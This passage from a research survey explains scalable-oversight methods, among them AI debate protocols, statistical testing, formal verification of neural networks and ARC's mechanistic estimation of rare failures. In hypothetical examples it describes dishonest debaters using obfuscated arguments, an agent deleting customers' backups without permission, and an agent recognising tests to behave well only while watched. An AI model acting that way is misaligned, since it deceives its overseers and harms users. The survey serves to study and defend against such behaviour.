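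However, both debaters need to know the exact counts. The number of steps in the best algorithm the paper cites grows slightly faster than the square root of the range. For this range, it takes more than 10³⁰ steps, or over 2,500 times the computation that trained Grok 4. Without that much computing power, Bob would have to guess which half was wrong each time. If Alice had miscounted by a single number, his chance of ending up at that number would be one in 2²⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁰.

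### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions. Dishonest debaters had many tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. The revised rules for machine debaters allow cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. If the debater and the copy give different meanings, the judge sees the contradiction. When debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

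Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stops obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a fast test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater replies that the number has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X either. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors. Nobody knows a way to do that in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step of the honest proof must be wrong without being able to say which. A judge who checks one step of each proof will almost certainly find both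 steps correct.

This example probably wouldn't defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than ruling them out with a primality test. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could build one by choosing a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, had about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong, and would support the answer if the judge accepted it. The debater could then do the same for that sub-claim. After ten such steps in defence of a wrong answer, about five of the sub-claims would be false, and the debater wouldn't need to know which ones.

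Honest arguments can look just as complicated. Diagrams of two honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. If an argument has 60 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 55%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial amounts of computation can establish only conclusions in the class MA. MA is like NP, except that the verifier can make random choices and has a small chance of error. In practice, people could trust an argument only if it were small enough for the debaters to search completely, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many false steps. Researchers have since designed protocols for both cases.

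### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives an honest debater a way to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of questions for human judges stays the same.

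Some steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. The theory treats human judgment as a black box that provides answers without the reasoning behind them. The debaters can also consult the box, and this access represents what a trained model has learned about how people would answer. The debaters must therefore predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' abilities.

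In one example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of raters depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions. If K is 1, changing the probability of each human answer by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by no more than one point. The protocol then asks for this many judgments of the disputed step:

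192 × (150K)² × ln 100

For K = 1, this is about 20 million judgments, which would take one person 166 working years at one judgment a minute. This number counts as a constant in the theorem because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A real system could probably work with far fewer raters, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

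Alice must also have enough computing power to write out her argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in the AI's terms but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. Under these rules, a programmer would have to document every part of a large program so thoroughly that each plausible objection already had an answer. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the main attraction of the original game, which was that debaters could examine a small part of an enormous argument without writing out the rest.

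### A prover and an estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) brings back debates about arguments that nobody has written out in full by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

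In each round, Alice also says whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. That probability is compared with the answer implied by his estimates for the parts of the claim or, in the last round, with a human judgment. Alice gains if she gets the direction of the discrepancy right and loses if she gets it wrong, with larger stakes for larger discrepancies.

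Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and saying that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range contains the smallest prime factor, but not which. If each of Alice's ten sub-claims is about that factor, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still give no chance to all ten being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, her sub-claim is probably true and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten more, his error typically falls to about one point, so she gets very little reward for lying.

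A dishonest Bob could use the same strategy against a true claim. If an honest argument needs 100 sub-claims to be true, Bob could say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the false claim about primes, so it rejects both. An honest prover is sure to succeed only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims can't change its conclusion much. She must also know whether her sub-claims are true.

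The guarantee for honest provers holds whatever strategy Bob uses, but the guarantee against dishonest provers depends on Alice's strategy. This second guarantee relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, some estimator can keep her reward for lying low, but a different strategy may require a different estimator. Alice's strategy keeps changing during training, so Bob has to keep adapting his. The guarantee also applies on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a few of them.

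Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is about 160,000 for five sub-claims, 11 billion for ten, and more than 10⁹¹ for 99. Alice must therefore divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give developers a practical way to build one. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Ordinary training might find a good enough estimator, but this would have to be tested by experiment. The 2025 version of the paper had an error in the main theorem's definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

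### Making a false conclusion depend on many lies

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random checks. The protocol handles the same kinds of stable argument, but its guarantee holds for each question. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning a debater doesn't need to adapt it to what the opponent does.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for how sensitive an argument can be. Alice answers the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

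1. Alice divides the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she gave earlier, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. This becomes the current claim in the next round.

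After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's judgment.

To calculate sensitivity, Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ that can't be negative. He considers every set of Alice's answers that would change her conclusion if all the answers in the set were reversed, and each such set must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total that meets this condition:

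ρ = min Σ tᵢ

Bob then chooses sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that has written a social-science paper and says a statistical assumption in it is justified because most correct, published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support it, a single wrong answer could change the result, and Bob would have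 to check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers that Alice says are supportive, out of 99 | Wrong answers needed for a false majority | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 |

If Alice starts with a false answer and these checks are repeated over d rounds, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false claim in each round. These chances multiply, so Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, that lower bound is 1 in 1,024, even though the full tree has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom.

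Developers would have to run about 4,700 independent debates to have a 99% chance of catching the lie. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so a person making one a minute would need about two 40-hour weeks. Judging all 9.5 billion claims would take the same person about 79,000 years. However, the number of debates needed still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With ten rounds instead of five, ρᵈ is just over a million.

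An argument in which every sub-claim must be true has a sensitivity of q, so Bob gains nothing over checking the parts at random. Mathematical proofs have this form, as does the false argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. Splitting the range of possible factors in two each round keeps the sensitivity at 2, but narrowing the candidates from every number up to the square root to a single one takes about 1,024 rounds. Bob's chance of finding the factor would be around one in 10³⁰⁸. The protocol makes it computationally feasible to refute obfuscated arguments only when they are also robust.

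Li and colleagues regard this as a natural restriction for questions that rely on human judgment, and they are probably right about many empirical claims. A conclusion that would change if one reviewer misread one paper deserves suspicion anyway. But many tasks that people want overseen aren't like this. For example, one bad line can make a program unsafe even if thousands of other lines are fine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check formal proofs of mathematical sub-claims while debate handles the fuzzier ones.

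### Why black-box judgment limits the savings

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can succeed with fewer checks if human judgment remains a black box and the sensitivity is at least ρ at every branching point. This holds even if an honest Bob works with the judge and both can see the entire tree of sub-claims.

Suppose that together they consult human judgment about m of the claims at the bottom. Because the argument is sensitive, some set of these claims would reverse the conclusion if the human answers to them were different, and the chance of consulting even one of them is at most m/ρᵈ. If they consult none of them, they see the same evidence whether the conclusion is true or false. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.8 × ρᵈ consultations, which is 820 when ρ is 4 and d is 5.

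This limit includes the predictions of human judgment that Bob makes himself. On the same tree, doubly-efficient debate could need only one question to a real person if the answers weren't random, but the debaters would first have to work through all 9.5 billion claims. Moving work from people to machines doesn't reduce the total number of consultations below the limit.

The proof also assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that knowing the answer to one doesn't help answer the others. This might no longer be true if someone could inspect the process that produces human judgments. Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. His proof turns the steps of a known computation into algebra, which nobody can do with a person's judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible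 that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption about its structure would help.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explores two such assumptions. Its goal is to remove the second debater, because debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Equal ability seems plausible if developers train both from the same model, but nothing guarantees that either will be honest. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that a single system can't prove every result that depends on a black box. If one wrong answer out of a million could change the result, the checker may have to examine all of them.

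One of their solutions is to require that the result stay the same when a small fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. The number of questions the checker asks is then roughly proportional to 1/ε, so tolerating errors in 5% of the answers takes on the order of 20 questions. Developers could try to make a task more robust by asking several people and using the majority answer. The other solution needs just one question but requires the black box to follow a simple algebraic formula, a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues show how to convert a database into this form, but human judgment is unlikely to fit it.

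The robust version is much like Li and colleagues' protocol, since both need a false conclusion to depend on many false answers. Chen and colleagues need everyone to know the full structure of the computation at the start, while Alice can divide up her claims during the debate. Removing the opponent therefore avoids having to trust that one debater will be honest, but the arguments must still be robust.

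### How much does the judge have to read?

A judge may need to do very little work even when the debaters do an enormous amount. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide correctly.

They describe a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its two inputs and its claimed output, then checks whether they match. Naming one gate takes log₂(size) bits, so the total is at most:

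log₂(size) + 3

For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds only one more. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't do much better, because a judge who reads very few bits can't take account of the whole input. The same method works for PSPACE problems. The judge's checking procedure is itself a computation, so Alice can write that out too and let Bob point to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

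These results are for debaters with unlimited computing power. In the billion-gate example, Alice must write down a billion outputs, which is easy for a modern computer. But debating a harder PSPACE problem well could take an exponential amount of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Their model also has no black box for human values, so it covers tasks like reading a bit, which are much easier than deciding whether a study is flawed.

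The difference between the two costs is clearest in the tree with 99 sub-claims at each branching point and five levels, if human answers are consistent:

| Method | Human judgments | Claims the debaters work through |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 9.5 billion | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 9.5 billion |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, sensitivity 4 | About 4,700 | At most 2.3 million |

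The last row is for a 99% chance of catching a false answer. Alice answers up to 495 sub-claims in each debate, though the total could be lower because she can reuse answers. This is the only row that depends on the argument being robust, and the count doesn't include the computation Alice needs to answer each sub-claim. If she can't answer them, she may lose even when she is honest and her original answer is right.

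### What experiments have tested

The first experiment, in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This showed that opponents could choose useful evidence for a weak judge. But a debater can't lie about the value of a revealed pixel, and the image is small enough to search, so the experiment could provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

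Barnes and Christiano's physics debates remain the most relevant evidence on that problem. Human debaters produced obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, without any special mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training may lead AI debaters to the same tactic. The worry seems reasonable, since a system rewarded for winning doesn't need to understand why an argument is hard to refute in order to use it.

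*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) later tested debate with language models. Li and colleagues describe this work as some evidence that debate helps certain limited models check the output of others. The models are now old, and the tests mostly used standard datasets. Better accuracy on these datasets doesn't show that an honest debater could find one false step in an argument too long to write out.

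More recently, Zhihong Shao and colleagues used the idea to train models to do mathematics. In their DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A proof is highly sensitive, because one false step can ruin it, so random checks would be a poor way to find mistakes. But the proof is already written out, and the critic can read all of it. These conditions are much closer to those for doubly-efficient debate than to those for a debate about a huge unwritten argument, so success here would be weak evidence for the harder case.

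Neither the prover-estimator paper nor Li and colleagues' paper trains language models with its protocol. Training may be difficult because the reward for honesty is small. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of rounds. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can pay up to 1. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but their debates reveal most lies only rarely. Experiments would have to show that models can learn from such infrequent feedback, and that their arguments for real tasks are robust enough to pass.

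The human judgments would also need testing. All the protocols that treat human judgment as a black box assume its answers are correct, or correct on average when people disagree. Repeating the debate can reduce random errors, but if most people make the same mistake about a step, an honest debater who knows the right answer will still lose.

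## What would it cost to establish that a trained network is safe?

A debate can expose a mistake in one answer, but before releasing an AI agent, a company also needs to know about actions nobody has seen yet. Suppose it wants to know how often its agent would delete a customer's backups without permission. It could run the agent many times and count the deletions, prove a limit that covers every situation, or estimate the rate by analysing the network's weights.

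### Testing

If the agent deletes the backups with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in N tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. A company that has seen no deletions in N tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. With a thousand tests and no deletions, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a billion, it would need about three billion tests with no deletions.

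The table below gives rough estimates of the resources needed to test a network with a hundred billion weights, using tests of 1,000 tokens each. The last column assumes that one person reads a result a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Computation | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 25 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 25,000 years |
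| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 25 million years |

Computation is a smaller obstacle to this testing than it might seem. Three billion short tests would take about a thousandth of the computation that trained Grok 4, although testing an agent that works through a million tokens per task would take a thousand times as much as that. People couldn't read so many results, so another program has to identify the failures. If that program misses half of them at random, the company can compensate by running twice as many tests, but more tests won't reveal a kind of failure that the program always misses.

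The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet. Suppose the agent deletes backups only when it finds a particular sentence in an email. Tests without that sentence won't reveal the problem, but an attacker who discovers it can send it to every customer. A capable agent might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Testers can search for such failures deliberately, and they often find some, but then they are no longer drawing a random sample. If they find nothing, they can't use the rule of three to work out how rare the failure is.

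### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover all the inputs, including ones that no tester would think of. Researchers have mostly studied such proofs for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A typical property to prove is that no input in a given range can push a certain output above a limit.

If someone fixed which ReLUs were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard software could check the property quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether some input breaks the property is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, and consider this expression:

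1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The expression equals 1 if at least one of its three inputs is true, and 0 if none is. A network can calculate one such expression for each condition in the puzzle and add up the results. The total can equal the number of conditions only if some input satisfies them all. (A few extra ReLUs deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

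This is a worst-case result, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can form up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. But within a limited range of inputs, many ReLUs stay on or stay off, so the software can skip most of the patterns.

Later verifiers save more time by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron and considering the on and off cases separately only when the ranges are too wide to settle the question. The calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x + (1 − x) is always 1, but adding the ranges of the two terms gives 0 to 2. This error tends to grow from layer to layer.

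Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. From 2022 its benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 1/700 as many as the hundred-billion-weight network in the testing example. The properties that verifiers check are also very narrow. A verifier might prove that changing certain pixels in one photograph can't change the label, but the proof doesn't cover any other photograph. Nobody has written an equally exact definition of a backup that the customer would want to keep.

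### Does understanding a network make proofs shorter?

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much understanding how a network works helps in proving how well it performs. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 17 million possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list.

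A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then has to check how the network compares numbers, but not its output on every list. For the unchecked lists, it must assume that the remaining details combine in the worst possible way, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

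The main difficulty was that small errors with no apparent pattern accumulated. Suppose an explanation of the network leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.001. If the directions are random, the effects add up to about 0.1. A proof can't assume that they are random, so it has to allow for every effect moving the output the same way, for a total of 10. In a larger network, this could make a guarantee worthless even if the explanation were nearly right.

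### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of schemes, each with three parts. A world model predicts how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that controls a power grid, the model might contain the physics of the grid and a range of possible weather, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout.

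A verifier could avoid some of the work of verifying a huge network by checking each plan the network produces, without explaining the network itself. A plan for running a power grid for the next hour, for example, is far simpler than the network that wrote it. The AI could also do the computationally demanding search for a safety proof, because a small, trusted program can check the finished proof without trusting whatever found it. The exact cautious guardrail that Bengio and colleagues studied belongs to the same family of approaches, and Scientist AI could supply a learned world model.

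Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a formal model, and that nobody can model people or biology accurately enough to prove that an AI's actions won't hurt anyone. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the current state of the world. Supporters can reply that the model only needs to be cautious. If it allows for every way a power station might respond, a plan that is safe under the model is safe in reality. But a model that allows for everything a person might do would rule out almost any plan that involves people.

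The approach is therefore most plausible for machines whose behaviour engineers already understand. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop the tools and try them on practical problems. Success with a power grid would be valuable, but it would not show whether anyone could write a specification for a general assistant.

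### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, looks for better estimates than sampling gives, instead of certainty. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts with a program that classifies each of an agent's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would search for inputs that make a catastrophe likely and train the agent to avoid it on those inputs. For this they need the probability of a catastrophe, even when catastrophes are far too rare to appear in a sample.

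Suppose the agent deletes the backups only if three things happen together: it finds the administrator's password, misreads an instruction and turns off the warnings. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take far fewer. About a million runs for each would give a rough estimate, since each condition would appear only about once. A hundred million runs for each would estimate each probability to within about 10%.

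All of this reduction in computation depends on the three actions being independent. If a hidden goal caused the agent to do all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The analysis therefore has to find any common cause inside the network.

ARC wants a complete explanation that another program can use to calculate the estimate. The explanation would be formal data, possibly as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial understanding that a person can follow.

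### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for every network, there is an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. The explanation can be no longer than a constant multiple of the number of weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must satisfy two limits:

time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

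Sampling with 1/ε² runs achieves the same error on average. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

As stated so far, the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by dividing the input into a context, such as a particular customer's computer system, and a remainder that the estimator has to average over. A single explanation must keep the average error within the limit across randomly chosen contexts, and there are far too many contexts for it to list the answers.

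The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour is like the behaviour it has seen. Suppose a function takes 20 bits as input, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would count 1 for each of the 100 tested inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the other million or so.

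This would be an absurd way to estimate the bias of a coin, but an agent trying to pass its tests could exploit the sampler's assumption by behaving well on every input the testers are likely to try.

ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator can still compete with sampling because large deviations must have causes. Suppose a simple analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a difference this large could not arise by chance if every output were like a separate coin toss, so something about the circuit must explain it. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Once an explanation identifies those ten bits, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations,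 which takes fewer runs than sampling.

If the estimator had time for only 512 runs, it would do just slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only about matching sampling in general. ARC hopes an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

The conjecture is bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, if it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because even if a particular estimator does worse than sampling, there may be a better one that nobody has found.

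### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, then applies a function such as ReLU to each result. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Their method never runs the network on an input. It carries a description of the whole distribution of inputs through the layers. In its simplest form, the description consists of each neuron's mean and variance, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. Write μ for the list of means, Σ for the table of variances and covariances, and W for a layer's weights. The calculation then goes as follows:

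1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiplying by the weights changes the means to Wμ and the table to WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step is exact if the earlier figures are.
3. For the ReLUs, the method treats the values as normally distributed and uses known formulas. For instance, if a value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, its average after the ReLU is about 0.4σ.
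4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer, and the means at the output are the estimate.

Step 3 is approximate because values that have passed through a ReLU are no longer normally distributed. For example, take a tiny network with inputs x and y, let A = ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y) and B = ReLU(x), and let the output be ReLU(2A − B). If the method tracks only means and variances, it estimates the average output as 0.74. Including the covariance between A and B lowers the estimate to 0.63. The true average is 0.52, and the remaining error arises because 2A − B is far from normally distributed.

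Cumulants can describe what is missing. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order ones are its variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how a distribution departs from one, including any joint pattern among three or more neurons. Cumulant propagation tracks all cumulants up to order K. Wide networks help because each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the total is much closer to a bell curve than 2A − B is. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

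The amount of computation grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. At a width of 256, there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, before removing duplicates. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order table, which cuts running time by a factor of about n. They also had to handle a neuron's relationship with itself more accurately than its relationship with other neurons. Without this and another small correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

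### How much faster is it?

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs and each involves multiplying by n × n tables of weights. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε². The proof holds for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and for fairly accurate estimates, which at a width of 256 means roughly the accuracy that sampling reaches with 65,000 runs or more.

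A factor of n could still be useless in practice if the hidden constants were large, so experiments are needed to check. On ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the new algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

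The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output became the probability of a value above 3. One version of their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling would almost certainly produce no such event, and the estimate would be zero.

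These are FLOP counts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that on a real computer the algorithms often take longer than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. This is probably the easiest limitation to fix.

Depth is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, going from four layers to 32 would make that limit 512 times larger. With sampling, extra layers make each run slower but don't increase the number of runs needed.

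The method has also had some success outside neural networks. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, related algorithms roughly match or beat sampling at counting the solutions to random logic puzzles and finding the volume of a region cut out by random planes. They do less well on the permanent, a sum over all the ways to pair the rows of a table with its columns. These problems are also random, so they contain no learned structure for the estimator to find.

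### The estimation contest

In 2026 ARC turned the problem for random MLPs into a public contest, hosted by the machine-learning platform AIcrowd. Each entry receives the weights of a network and has to estimate the average output of every neuron in the final layer. Entries can use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd counts the FLOP they use, so fast hardware gives no advantage.

In a warm-up round on networks with eight hidden layers, the leading entries appeared to combine cumulant propagation with small learned networks. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

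*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled from public write-ups with the help of a language model, suggests why the original method struggled. One entrant found that successive doublings of the number of layers multiplied the error of ARC's third-order algorithm by 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a 61.5 GB machine when the network had 16 layers. An error in a neuron's mean passes to the next layer at nearly its full size, so errors accumulate across layers. Neurons close to switching on also tend to switch together, which is easy to miss when a formula treats them separately.

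Cumulants were still useful when combined with random sampling. One entrant calculated the averages at the sixth layer and used them to correct for chance error in the sample, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 2.4. But the census isn't a reliable guide to the best available method, because the teams at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

Sampling is thus still hard to beat on deep random networks, even when the inputs follow a known mathematical formula. This is stronger evidence against the current algorithms than against the principle behind them. But language models are also deep, and training makes them much less like the random networks the theory covers.

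### Explaining a network while it trains

In a random network, the low-order cumulants are usually the important ones. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are too many to track them all, so the estimator would need an explanation that identifies which ones matter. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Their method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its accuracy guarantees hold only at the random starting point, before training changes the network.

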